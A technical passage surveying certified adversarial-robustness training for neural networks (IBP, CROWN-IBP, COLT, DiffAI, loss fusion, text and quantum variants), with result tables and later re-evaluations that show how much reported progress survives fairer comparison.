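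Balunovic and Vechev reported much better results than CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. At 8/255 the order was reversed. The table takes COLT's scores at 8/255 from *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, and uses the CROWN-IBP network with κ ending at 0.5, whose standard error is closest to COLT's:

| CIFAR-10 radius | Training | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
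| 2/255 | COLT | 21.6% | 39.5% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.48% | 46.03% |
| 8/255 | COLT | 48.3% | 73.3% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 45.47% | 69.55% |

COLT did better at 2/255 with a four-layer network, which has fewer layers than the DM-large network CROWN-IBP used. COLT's verification was also much more thorough. ETH Zurich (2020), which published the code, warns that certifying the 10,000 test images can take several days and requires Gurobi, an optimisation solver, whereas CROWN-IBP's figure comes from a single backward pass per image. But the solver can't explain the whole difference at 2/255, because PGD caused errors on 40.28% of images for CROWN-IBP's network, more than the 39.5% that COLT failed to verify for its own.

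*Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) suggests a reason for COLT's weaker result at the larger radius. COLT uses regularisation terms to keep its convex sets small but never directly minimises a bound on the loss. In experiments with a related method, when a hidden layer's set was loose, strong attacks inside it were easy to find, and the resulting points lay far from its boundary. Training against such points does not necessarily tighten the set, and a larger radius makes loose sets more likely.

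## How far beyond small image classifiers did the training reach?

Every network described so far sorts small images into ten classes or fewer. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers also tried interval training on a thousand classes, on much deeper networks and on text.

### ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels

ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Gowal and colleagues shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels and trained a residual network called WideResNet-10-10 on crops of 56 by 56. It had 1.8 million hidden units, almost eight times as many as DM-large, but only 8 million weights. They chose a radius of 1/255, half the smaller of the two CIFAR-10 radii, and raised ε over half of the 200,000 training steps. The network was too large for their mixed-integer solver, so its verified error on 10,000 validation images comes from interval bounds alone:

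| Training | Standard error | PGD error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.84% | 100.00% | – |
| PGD | 51.52% | 70.03% | – |
| IBP | 84.04% | 90.88% | 93.87% |

A network that always gives the same answer is correct on one image in a thousand, so its verified error is 99.9%. Interval bounds verified the IBP network on 613 images, compared with about 10 for a constant answer. As far as Gowal and colleagues knew, nobody had proved a better result than a constant answer's on ImageNet before. The result shows that interval bounds can stay informative in a network of this size if ε rises slowly enough.

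The IBP network is of little use as a classifier, because it misclassifies 84% of unperturbed images, compared with 49% after ordinary training. The PGD-trained network classifies about 30% of images correctly under PGD attack, nearly twice as many as the IBP network classifies correctly without an attack. For the IBP network to be more robust, a stronger attack would have to make the PGD-trained network misclassify at least two thirds of the images it classified correctly under PGD. Nobody can rule that out without a proof, but the certificate came with a very large loss of accuracy.

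### Residual networks in DiffAI

A residual network adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output. These skip connections had made it practical to train networks with dozens of layers. Mirman and colleagues extended DiffAI to such networks in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*. In deep networks, the bounds can grow until they overflow the computer's number format before the loss is computed, so training has no usable loss to minimise.

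Their main idea was the abstract layer, which leaves the network's ordinary calculation alone and changes only the description that the analysis carries. They used DiffAI's hybrid zonotopes and proposed three kinds of abstract layer:

- A correlation layer turns the separate radii of chosen units into new shared error terms. The set of points stays the same, but later layers can now cancel these errors.
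- A decorrelation layer moves chosen shared terms back into the units' own radii, which saves memory and loses precision.
- DeepLoss penalises overlap between the intervals of units at an intermediate layer, so that training gets a signal even if the bounds overflow further on.

Elision turns out to be a special case. If a plain box reaches the hidden layer of the example network, a correlation layer rewrites it with two new error terms:

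h1 = 1.0 + 0.4·e4

h2 = 0.3 + 0.3·e5

The margin over class 1 is then 0.7 + 0.6·e5, which is at least 0.10, and the margin over class 2 is 0.65 + 0.4·e4 − 0.3·e5, which is at least −0.05. Elision gives the same bounds. Mirman and colleagues put a correlation layer before the last linear layer of every network.

They also designed a small language for training objectives. "Point" stands for the ordinary loss at the image and "Box" for the loss from interval bounds. "Sub" shrinks the box by a given factor, and "Mix" takes a weighted average of two objectives. The recipe of Gowal and colleagues then becomes

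Mix(Point, Sub(r, Box), λ)

where r rises from 0 to 1 and λ, the weight of the box loss, from 0 to 0.5. Other terms replace the image with an attacked version of it, or put a smaller box around a random point in the ball. The random boxes made a difference on SkipNet-18, an 18-layer network with four skip connections. The recipe above left that network guessing, with 10.2% accuracy, while a version with random boxes trained successfully.

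These are their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, including two plain convolutional networks that they list in an appendix:

| Network | Hidden units | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvSmall (plain) | 4,852 | 57.4% | 75.1% |
| ConvLargeIBP (plain) | 230,000 | 53.8% | 72.8% |
| ResNet-Tiny | 312,000 | 59.8% | 76.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 558,000 | 67.7% | 77.7% |
| ResNet-Large | 640,000 | 61.9% | 97.0% |
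| ResNet-34 | 967,000 | 64.9% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-100 | 4.5 million | 63.6% | 78.1% |

ResNet-34 has 25 million weights. DenseNet-100 has only 748,000, but its 99 layers produce far more intermediate values than any earlier network trained for provable robustness. The network was too large to verify with hybrid zonotopes, so its verified error was computed with boxes and may be slightly too high.

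All of these networks except ResNet-Large had a verified error clearly below the 90% that results from always giving the same answer. But ConvSmall, with fewer than 5,000 hidden units, had a lower verified error than any residual network in the table, and also did better than DenseNet-100, which has more than 900 times as many units.

The abstract layers also made only a modest contribution. On ResNet-Tiny, a few well-placed ones lowered the verified error from 82.3% to 80.4% with one training recipe, but lengthened each epoch from 130 to 220 seconds. With the recipe of Gowal and colleagues, the same layers raised the error from 80.4% to 80.8%. ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100 used only one, before the last linear layer. Mirman and colleagues suspect that these two networks could first learn a small provable network along the short paths that skip connections create. If so, their nominal depth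 overstates how many layers the bounds had to cross. ResNet-Large fits this explanation, because even its shortest path is long and the analysis verified it on only 3% of images. But Mirman and colleagues also trained it for less time, stopping after 100 epochs.

### Bounding the loss instead of the margins

CROWN-IBP was too slow for ImageNet because the cost of its backward pass grows with the number of classes. Loss fusion, which Xu, Shi and colleagues introduced in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, removes this factor. The cross-entropy is log S, where

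S = 1 + Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ)

and S is a single number however many classes there are. Loss fusion bounds it in three steps:

1. An interval pass finds a range for every hidden unit and every margin.
2. Over each margin's range, a straight line replaces exp(−mⱼ). The function is convex, so the line that joins its values at the two ends of the range is never below it.
3. The sum of these lines is one linear upper bound on S in terms of the last hidden layer. The backward pass carries it to the input as a single row.

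The logarithm of the result is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In the example network, intervals put the margin over class 1 between 0.10 and 1.30, and the margin over class 2 between −0.05 and 1.35. The two lines add up to

S ≤ 2.96 − 0.57·h1 − 0.49·h2

The lowest value of h1 is 0.6. With α = 0, the lower line for h2 is 0, so S is at most 2.62 and the loss at most 0.96. Bounding the two margins separately, also with α = 0, gives a loss bound of 0.99, and intervals give 1.08. The true maximum is 0.87. The fused bound is tighter here because h2 raises one margin and lowers the other. Separate bounds use a low h2 for class 1 and a high h2 for class 2, while in the sum the two effects partly cancel before any line replaces the ReLU. Xu and colleagues prove that the fused bound is never looser than the cross-entropy of the margin bounds it starts from.

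They also automated the whole calculation. Their library follows the graph of operations in a PyTorch model and derives the bounds, much as automatic differentiation derives gradients, so nobody has to work out the backward pass by hand for a new architecture. For a seven-layer convolutional network, CNN-7, they measured these times per epoch:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes |
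|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12 seconds | 57 seconds |
| IBP | 22 seconds | 112 seconds |
| Linear bound without loss fusion | 56 seconds | out of memory |
| Linear bound with loss fusion | 33 seconds | 163 seconds |

On Tiny ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with 200 classes, they trained four architectures at ε = 1/255, with and without the linear bound:

| Network | PGD error, IBP | PGD error, loss fusion | Verified error, IBP | Verified error, loss fusion |
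|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 81.05% | 80.96% | 87.96% | 87.31% |
| DenseNet | 80.32% | 80.52% | 86.87% | 85.44% |
| WideResNet | 79.40% | 79.48% | 85.15% | 84.14% |
| ResNeXt | 80.17% | 79.80% | 87.70% | 86.95% |

Verified error fell in all four cases, by 0.65 to 1.43 points. PGD error hardly changed, and it rose slightly for two networks. The tighter bound may therefore have made these networks easier to verify without making them more robust.

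On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, a WideResNet trained with loss fusion had a standard error of 83.77%, a PGD error of 89.74% and a verified error of 91.27%. That is 873 verified images in 10,000, compared with 613 for Gowal and colleagues. Xu and colleagues did not train the same network with plain IBP on this dataset, so the better network or recipe may explain part of the gain. The true worst-case errors of the two networks could also be almost equal, since Xu and colleagues' lies between 89.74% and 91.27% and Gowal and colleagues' between 90.88% and 93.87%.

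On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their lowest verified error was 66.62%, achieved with CNN-7 and barely below CROWN-IBP's 66.94%. DenseNet, WideResNet and ResNeXt all did worse, so more elaborate architectures brought no benefit here either.

### From pixels to words

Text seems a poor fit for boxes, because an attacker replaces whole words instead of adjusting numbers slightly. But a network that reads text first turns each word into a vector, and a box can contain a set of vectors. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, gave each word up to eight similar words as substitutes and allowed the attacker to replace every word at once. A typical film review then has about 10³¹ variants. If φ(w)ⱼ is coordinate j of the vector for word w, the box for a position in the text is

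lⱼ = smallest φ(w)ⱼ,  uⱼ = largest φ(w)ⱼ

over the original word and all its substitutes. For instance, if three interchangeable words had the vectors (0.2, 0.5), (0.4, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.4), the first coordinate would range from 0.1 to 0.4 and the second from 0.3 to 0.5. The box also contains vectors that belong to no word, which makes the bounds looser but never wrong.

From there, the usual rules apply. Networks for text also multiply activations by one another, so Jia and colleagues added a rule that bounds each product by the smallest and largest of the four products of the end points. They added a similar rule for softmax, which turns scores into weights that sum to 1. During training, they grew each box from the original word's vector to its full size.

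Word vectors from a standard collection fit badly into boxes, so Jia and colleagues passed each vector through a small trainable layer before drawing the box. Training could then rearrange the vectors to suit intervals. Without this layer, they could certify at most 52.2% of the development examples.

They tested on IMDB, where the network decides whether a film review is positive, and on SNLI, where it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The attack was a genetic algorithm that combines promising substitutions. The table shows a convolutional network on IMDB and a simpler network, which adds up the word vectors, on SNLI:

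| Dataset | Training | Standard error | Error under attack | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Ordinary | 11% | 92.1% | 99.9% |
| | IBP | 19% | 25.0% | 25.8% |
| SNLI | Ordinary | 17% | 59.5% | 97.7% |
| | IBP | 21% | 25.0% | 27.3% |

The certified accuracy was 74.2% on IMDB and 72.7% on SNLI. Both are far above any certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but the tasks have only two and three classes, so always giving the same answer would score about 50% and 33%. The loss in accuracy was also moderate, at eight points on IMDB and four on SNLI. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took more than three hours.

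Enlarging the boxes gradually during training mattered less for text than it had for images. Training with full-sized boxes from the start lowered the IMDB network's certified accuracy by about five points, whereas on MNIST at ε = 0.4 it had prevented learning. The text networks were shallow, which probably kept their early bounds from exploding.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, considered an attacker who can make at most δ substitutions. A box can't represent this limit, because it lets every position vary at once. They used a simplex instead. Its corners are the original text and every version that differs from it by one substitution, with each of these versions moved δ times as far from the original. For example, suppose δ = 2, and replacing one word shifts the input by a while replacing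 another shifts it by b. Replacing both shifts it by a + b, which is halfway between 2a and 2b and so lies inside the simplex. They passed the corners through the first layer, took the smallest and largest value of each unit, and continued with ordinary intervals.

Text also let them do something that is impossible with images. The attacker has finitely many options, so they could try them all, up to 1.4 million for a single sentence, and measure the exact worst-case error. They used SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and AG News, a collection of news items sorted by topic. Characters could change only to a neighbouring key on the keyboard, and words only to a synonym:

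| Task | Training | Standard error | Error under attack | Exact worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 3 characters | Adversarial | 21.0% | 25.1% | 74.2% |
| | IBP | 25.8% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| SST, 3 words | Adversarial | 15.0% | 23.2% | 25.4% |
| | IBP | 18.3% | 22.8% | 23.5% |
| AG News, 2 characters | Adversarial | 9.5% | 14.5% | 18.4% |
| | IBP | 12.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% |

On the first task, adversarial training looked slightly better than IBP under the attack, but adversarial training's exact error was almost three times the error the attack found. Synonym substitution left far fewer variants for the attack to miss, and IBP's advantage shrank to 1.9 points, less than the 3.3 points it lost on unperturbed sentences.

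Huang and colleagues tested only networks with few layers and expected the bounds to loosen with depth. Xu and colleagues later trained a Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to classify SST sentences with up to six substituted words. Its verified error, averaged over five runs, was 23.4% with IBP and 22.6% with a linear bound for the last step. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that IBP gave no usable certificate for BERT, a much larger pretrained Transformer, because the interval bounds grow exponentially with depth.

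### Quantum circuits

*Quantum Interval Bound Propagation for Certified Training of Quantum Neural Networks* (Andrews, Kim and Mishra, 2026) applies interval training to variational quantum classifiers. These classifiers store an image in the state of a few qubits, apply gates whose adjustable angles serve as weights, and read the class scores from measurements.

The quantum models are tiny compared with ordinary networks. The example circuit in Andrews and colleagues' paper has two layers of four rotation gates each, so it has eight adjustable angles. The state of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, and each can hold one pixel value, so ten qubits are enough for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

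Andrews and colleagues track an interval for the real and the imaginary part of every amplitude of the quantum state. A rotation gate with a fixed angle multiplies the amplitudes by a fixed matrix, so the rule for affine layers applies. The gates that link two qubits only rearrange the amplitudes. Measurement squares the amplitudes, and the resulting bounds on the class scores go into the same κ-weighted loss that Gowal and colleagues used.

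Interval bounds are also loose for quantum circuits. A rotation gate with angle θ combines amplitudes in pairs, with weights cos(θ/2) and sin(θ/2). If both intervals in a pair have the same width, interval arithmetic widens them by a factor of |cos(θ/2)| + |sin(θ/2)|, which can reach 1.41, although a rotation doesn't enlarge the true set. Andrews and colleagues therefore also tried affine arithmetic, which keeps shared error terms as a zonotope does but takes more computation. They report that the certified accuracy comes close to the ordinary test accuracy. But each additional qubit doubles the number of amplitudes to track, so this kind of training is limited to circuits that an ordinary computer can simulate.

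## How much of the reported progress survives fairer comparison?

The image results for DiffAI, IBP and CROWN-IBP come from papers that used different losses, verifiers, test samples and training budgets, so some of the apparent progress may come from these differences. Since 2021, other researchers have improved and retrained these methods under more equal conditions.

### The CIFAR-10 correction

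IBP's headline result on CIFAR-10 is its verified error at 8/255, which Gowal and colleagues reported as 68.44% with interval bounds and 67.96% with a solver. Zhang and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the IBP paper, report in a footnote that this result required adding a loss on PGD-perturbed images to the training objective in that paper. Without the added loss, the verified error is 73.52% with interval bounds and 72.91% with the solver.

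The correction reduces IBP's improvement over Wong and colleagues at this radius from 10.3 points to 5.3. It also reduces IBP's lead over Dvijotham and colleagues, for whom Gowal and colleagues list 73.33%, from 5.4 points to 0.4. The 73.33% figure is for a slightly smaller radius, 7.65/255, so this second comparison somewhat understates IBP's lead.

The advantage of large networks also shrinks. In the original results, the large network's verified error under IBP at 8/255 was five percentage points lower than the small network's. When Zhang and colleagues trained both networks without the extra loss, the difference was between 0.36 and 1.90 points, depending on the schedule for κ.

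The correction makes CROWN-IBP's lead over IBP look bigger. CROWN-IBP's verified error of 66.94% is 1.5 points below the published interval figure for IBP and 6.6 points below the corrected one. Zhang and colleagues recommend the second comparison, but it overstates the lead because their training schedule also helped IBP. Their own best IBP network had a verified error of 70.81%, 3.9 points above CROWN-IBP's.

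The missing loss also makes the evidence on training time harder to interpret. Gowal and colleagues reported 71.70% for a short run of 350 passes through the data, which is better than the corrected result for the full 3,200 passes. The short run probably used the extra loss as well, which would make it weak evidence of how plain IBP performs with little training.

### Verifiers, samples and pixel scales

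Gowal and colleagues used a solver for their main results, while Zhang and colleagues used interval bounds, or a linear bound on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. To keep the comparison fair, Zhang and colleagues took IBP's interval figures from the earlier paper. They reported that CROWN-IBP lowered the verified error at 2/255 from 55.88% to 46.03%, almost ten points. But a solver lowers the IBP network's verified error to 49.98%. It could also lower CROWN-IBP's, so with a solver for both, CROWN-IBP would lead by at least 3.95 points, but not necessarily by ten.

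DiffAI's scores are the hardest to compare because Mirman and colleagues tested on only 500 images. With that few, a verified error near 50% is uncertain by more than four points in either direction, compared with about one point for 10,000 images. Zhang and colleagues list DiffAI's verified error on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 as 47.8%. Chance alone could move that figure above IBP's 49.98% or below CROWN-IBP's 46.03%.

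Xiao and colleagues had listed DiffAI with 64.8% at a radius of 0.03 on normalised images. Normalisation divides each pixel value by the standard deviation of its colour channel, about 0.2, so the radius on the original scale is about 0.006, or 1.5/255. This is close to the 2/255 mentioned earlier, yet the two listings are 17 points apart. That gap is far larger than sampling error could explain, so the figures must come from different networks or verifiers.

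### Unequal training budgets

Few groups could copy a CIFAR-10 run of 3,200 passes through the training data on 32 tensor processing cores, but the results did not depend on that hardware. Zhang and colleagues retrained their best CROWN-IBP networks on four ordinary graphics cards and got verified errors of 45.50% at 2/255 and 67.11% at 8/255, within about half a percentage point of the originals. Longer training also added little on SVHN, where Gowal and colleagues came within one percentage point of their 2,200-pass result with 240 passes.

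On MNIST, CROWN-IBP had a longer schedule than the IBP baseline, as mentioned earlier. Zhang and colleagues report its verified errors on both schedules:

| ε_test | IBP, best baseline | CROWN-IBP, IBP's schedule | CROWN-IBP, own schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.75% | 4.22% | 4.13% |
| 0.3 | 8.47% | 7.01% | 7.02% |
| 0.4 | 14.80% | 12.84% | 12.06% |

The separate schedule mattered only at ε = 0.4, where it accounts for 0.8 of CROWN-IBP's 2.7-point lead.

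### Does better initialisation close the gap?

Shi and colleagues' changes to plain IBP, mainly better initial weights and batch normalisation, let it match or beat CROWN-IBP on most benchmarks. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the improved IBP had a verified error of 6.90%, compared with 7.02% for CROWN-IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the errors were 65.03% for IBP and 66.94% for CROWN-IBP. CROWN-IBP kept a lead only at 2/255, with an error of 46.03% compared with 47.15% for IBP.

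These scores come from different networks, so the architecture may explain part of the change. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, removed that difference by training both methods in one software library with the settings of Shi and colleagues. Converted from accuracies to errors, their CIFAR-10 results are:

| Radius | Training | Standard error | Error under attack | Verified error |
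|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 32.65% | 42.50% | 46.79% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 32.74% | 42.18% | 46.03% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 51.96% | 63.07% | 66.37% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 53.17% | 64.32% | 66.87% |

Each method leads at one radius, by less than a percentage point. The verified errors may be somewhat too high because they were computed with CROWN, which can do badly on interval-trained networks. But the errors under attack, which don't depend on the verifier, show the same pattern. This suggests that the linear bound adds little under these settings when the initial weights are good, which supports the view that its main benefit was to help training overcome poor initial weights.

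### Retuning every method

Researchers usually tune their new method carefully but compare it with the published scores of older methods. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) put the main certified training methods into one library, tuned each systematically and verified them all in the same way. Nearly every method beat its published results, by about as much as the gains typically reported for new algorithms. The advantage of recent methods over the retuned older ones shrank considerably.

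The next table gives some of these results, again as errors, with the standard error in brackets. SABR and MTL-IBP are later methods that combine interval bounds with attacks.

| Dataset and ε_test | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 6.20% (1.46%) | 6.10% (1.52%) | 6.32% (1.34%) | 6.10% (1.26%) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 44.01% (32.51%) | 42.89% (32.40%) | 36.39% (22.14%) | 35.59% (21.18%) |
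| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 64.72% (51.49%) | 67.41% (51.75%) | 64.66% (47.29%) | 64.59% (45.72%) |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 80.18% (73.23%) | 77.86% (71.56%) | 79.04% (69.42%) | 72.27% (64.03%) |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, plain IBP is within 0.13 points of the best verified error, although its error on unperturbed images is almost six points higher than MTL-IBP's. CROWN-IBP has the worst verified error, 2.7 points higher than IBP's. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP is 1.1 points better than IBP, but MTL-IBP beats both by more than seven points. On MNIST, all four methods are practically equal. *CTBENCH* also reports that certified networks share many of their mistakes, so switching methods often doesn't help with the most difficult images.

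Even this tuning missed good settings. CROWN-IBP's verified error of 67.41% at 8/255 is worse than the 66.94% that Zhang and colleagues had published years earlier using a weaker verifier. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the search covered a fixed grid of settings for each benchmark, with up to 250 training runs, and minimized only verified error. It may therefore have passed over networks with almost the same verified error and a much lower standard error.

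### Comparing the whole trade-off

Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare methods by their Pareto fronts and argue against choosing one network per method. A network belongs to the front if no other network is at least as good on both standard and verified error and better on one. One method is clearly better than another only if its front is better everywhere.

The fronts were found with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next settings to try. The search varied all the important settings together, including the learning rate, the length of the ramp, ε_train, and the starting and final values of κ and β. Every method got 300 training runs per benchmark, in three separate searches of 100, on the same seven-layer convolutional network. The searches scored networks using bounds that are quick to compute. Afterwards, a complete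 verifier checked a selection of networks from each front, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

For each method, the table gives the network with the lowest verified error among those that Kaulen and colleagues set against earlier results, with its standard error in brackets:

| Dataset and ε_test | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 6.00% (1.48%) | 6.75% (2.06%) | 6.45% (1.25%) | 6.27% (1.34%) |
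| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 44.01% (30.82%) | 39.06% (23.67%) | 35.56% (19.85%) | 35.46% (20.13%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 64.65% (49.02%) | 65.59% (47.53%) | 65.04% (45.07%) | 64.73% (45.82%) |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 78.40% (67.88%) | 77.80% (69.18%) | 71.14% (59.39%) | 69.33% (60.25%) |

On CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP gained most from the new search. At 2/255, its verified error is now five points lower than IBP's and its standard error seven points lower, a much larger lead than in *CTBENCH*. The linear bound is therefore still useful at small radii, even with good initial weights. But when the results of all four methods are pooled, every point on the Pareto front at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet comes from SABR or MTL-IBP rather than IBP or CROWN-IBP.

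At 8/255 all four methods have networks on the joint front, and the differences are small. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. They also say that IBP and CROWN-IBP offer the best guarantees for users who want high standard accuracy, but the networks in their comparison with earlier results don't support this. The more accurate of the two IBP networks there has a standard error of 47.41% and a verified error of 64.91%, and the MTL-IBP network in the table above has lower errors on both measures. Any advantage for IBP or CROWN-IBP must come from other points on the fronts and is probably slight, since retraining with different random seeds moved results by up to half a point, and Kaulen and colleagues ignore differences smaller than that.

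The search also tested two choices from the original papers. The first was the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss. Later researchers had often dropped it, but κ, which controls the shift, was one of the most important settings for both IBP and CROWN-IBP. The second was the final value of β in CROWN-IBP. On CIFAR-10, a high value worked best at 2/255 and a value near zero worked best at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues had made the same choice based on which older method did better at each radius, and the search found the same pattern without using that information.

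Long verification runs made little difference to these comparisons. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 100 seconds per image gave the same fronts as 1,000 seconds, and for MTL-IBP at 2/255 it cut the total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208. At 8/255, bounds that take little compute ranked the selected networks in the same order as the complete verifier did, both among the IBP networks and among the CROWN-IBP networks. The early papers' use of different verifiers therefore matters mostly at small radii.

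### Tuning on the test set

Researchers in this field commonly choose settings by their results on the test images, then report results on those same images. The practice goes back to the early papers. Gowal and colleagues chose ε_train for each MNIST radius, and the final κ, by which values gave the best reported result. Choosing among a handful of networks inflates a score only slightly, but searching over hundreds of settings can inflate it more.

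Kaulen and colleagues also tuned on the test set in their main experiments, so that others could compare the results, and then measured the effect of doing so. They repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. Every front at 2/255 and almost every front at 8/255 was worse than its counterpart from tuning on the test set. They conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated how well these networks do on new images. However, if the final networks were trained on only the remaining four fifths of the images, part of the drop comes from the smaller training set.

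### Smaller boxes and attacked images

The most successful later methods give up the guaranteed upper bound during training and leave the proof to a verifier afterwards. SABR (2023) runs an attack, then propagates a small box near the point it finds instead of the whole ball. In the example network, the worst input is (0.4, 0.4). A box of radius 0.05 centred at (0.45, 0.4) contains this point and stays inside the ball. Interval bounds with elision give a loss of 0.91 on this small box and 1.08 on the full box, while the true maximum is 0.87. MTL-IBP (2024) takes a weighted average of the interval loss and the loss on an attacked image. It belongs to a family called expressive losses, which can be set anywhere between the attack loss and the interval loss. Training for IBP's 68.44% result had already combined the two losses in 2018 by adding a PGD loss.

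In AD-CERT, the method of *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, a second network that has already had PGD training acts as a teacher. On an attacked image, the new network must match the class probabilities that the teacher gives for the original image, while an interval loss keeps it verifiable. AD-CERT reached a verified accuracy of 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255, the best reported for ReLU networks. SortNet, whose special architecture limits how fast its outputs can change, does better at 8/255, with 40.39%. As verified errors, these scores compare with the earlier ones as follows:

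| Method | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear relaxation, 2018 | 46.11% | 78.22% |
| IBP, 2018, with solver | 49.98% | 67.96% (72.91% without the PGD loss) |
| CROWN-IBP, 2019 | 46.03% | 66.94% |
| IBP, retuned in 2026 | 44.01% | 64.65% |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned in 2026 | 39.06% | 65.59% |
| AD-CERT, 2026 | 34.92% | 64.16% |
| SortNet | 43.06% | 59.61% |

At 8/255, plain IBP has improved by 8.3 points since 2018 through better initial weights, a different network and more thorough tuning. All the new losses together add only another half point for ReLU networks. At 2/255, the same kind of retuning improved IBP by six points, and AD-CERT is nine points better than that, so new methods account for more than half of the progress there. This division is rough, because the scores come from different groups and AD-CERT has not been retuned in the same way. AD-CERT was reported to have the best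 verified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, but its verified error of 71.81% is below only the 72.27% for MTL-IBP in *CTBENCH*, not the 69.33% that Kaulen and colleagues found after retuning MTL-IBP.

Better verifiers can't lower the verified error at 8/255 much further, because a standard set of strong attacks already causes errors on 63.31% of images for the AD-CERT network, less than one point below its verified error. Its teacher, which nobody can verify, has a lower error of 58.01% under the same attacks. The teacher also misclassifies 26.45% of unperturbed images, compared with 46.31% for AD-CERT.
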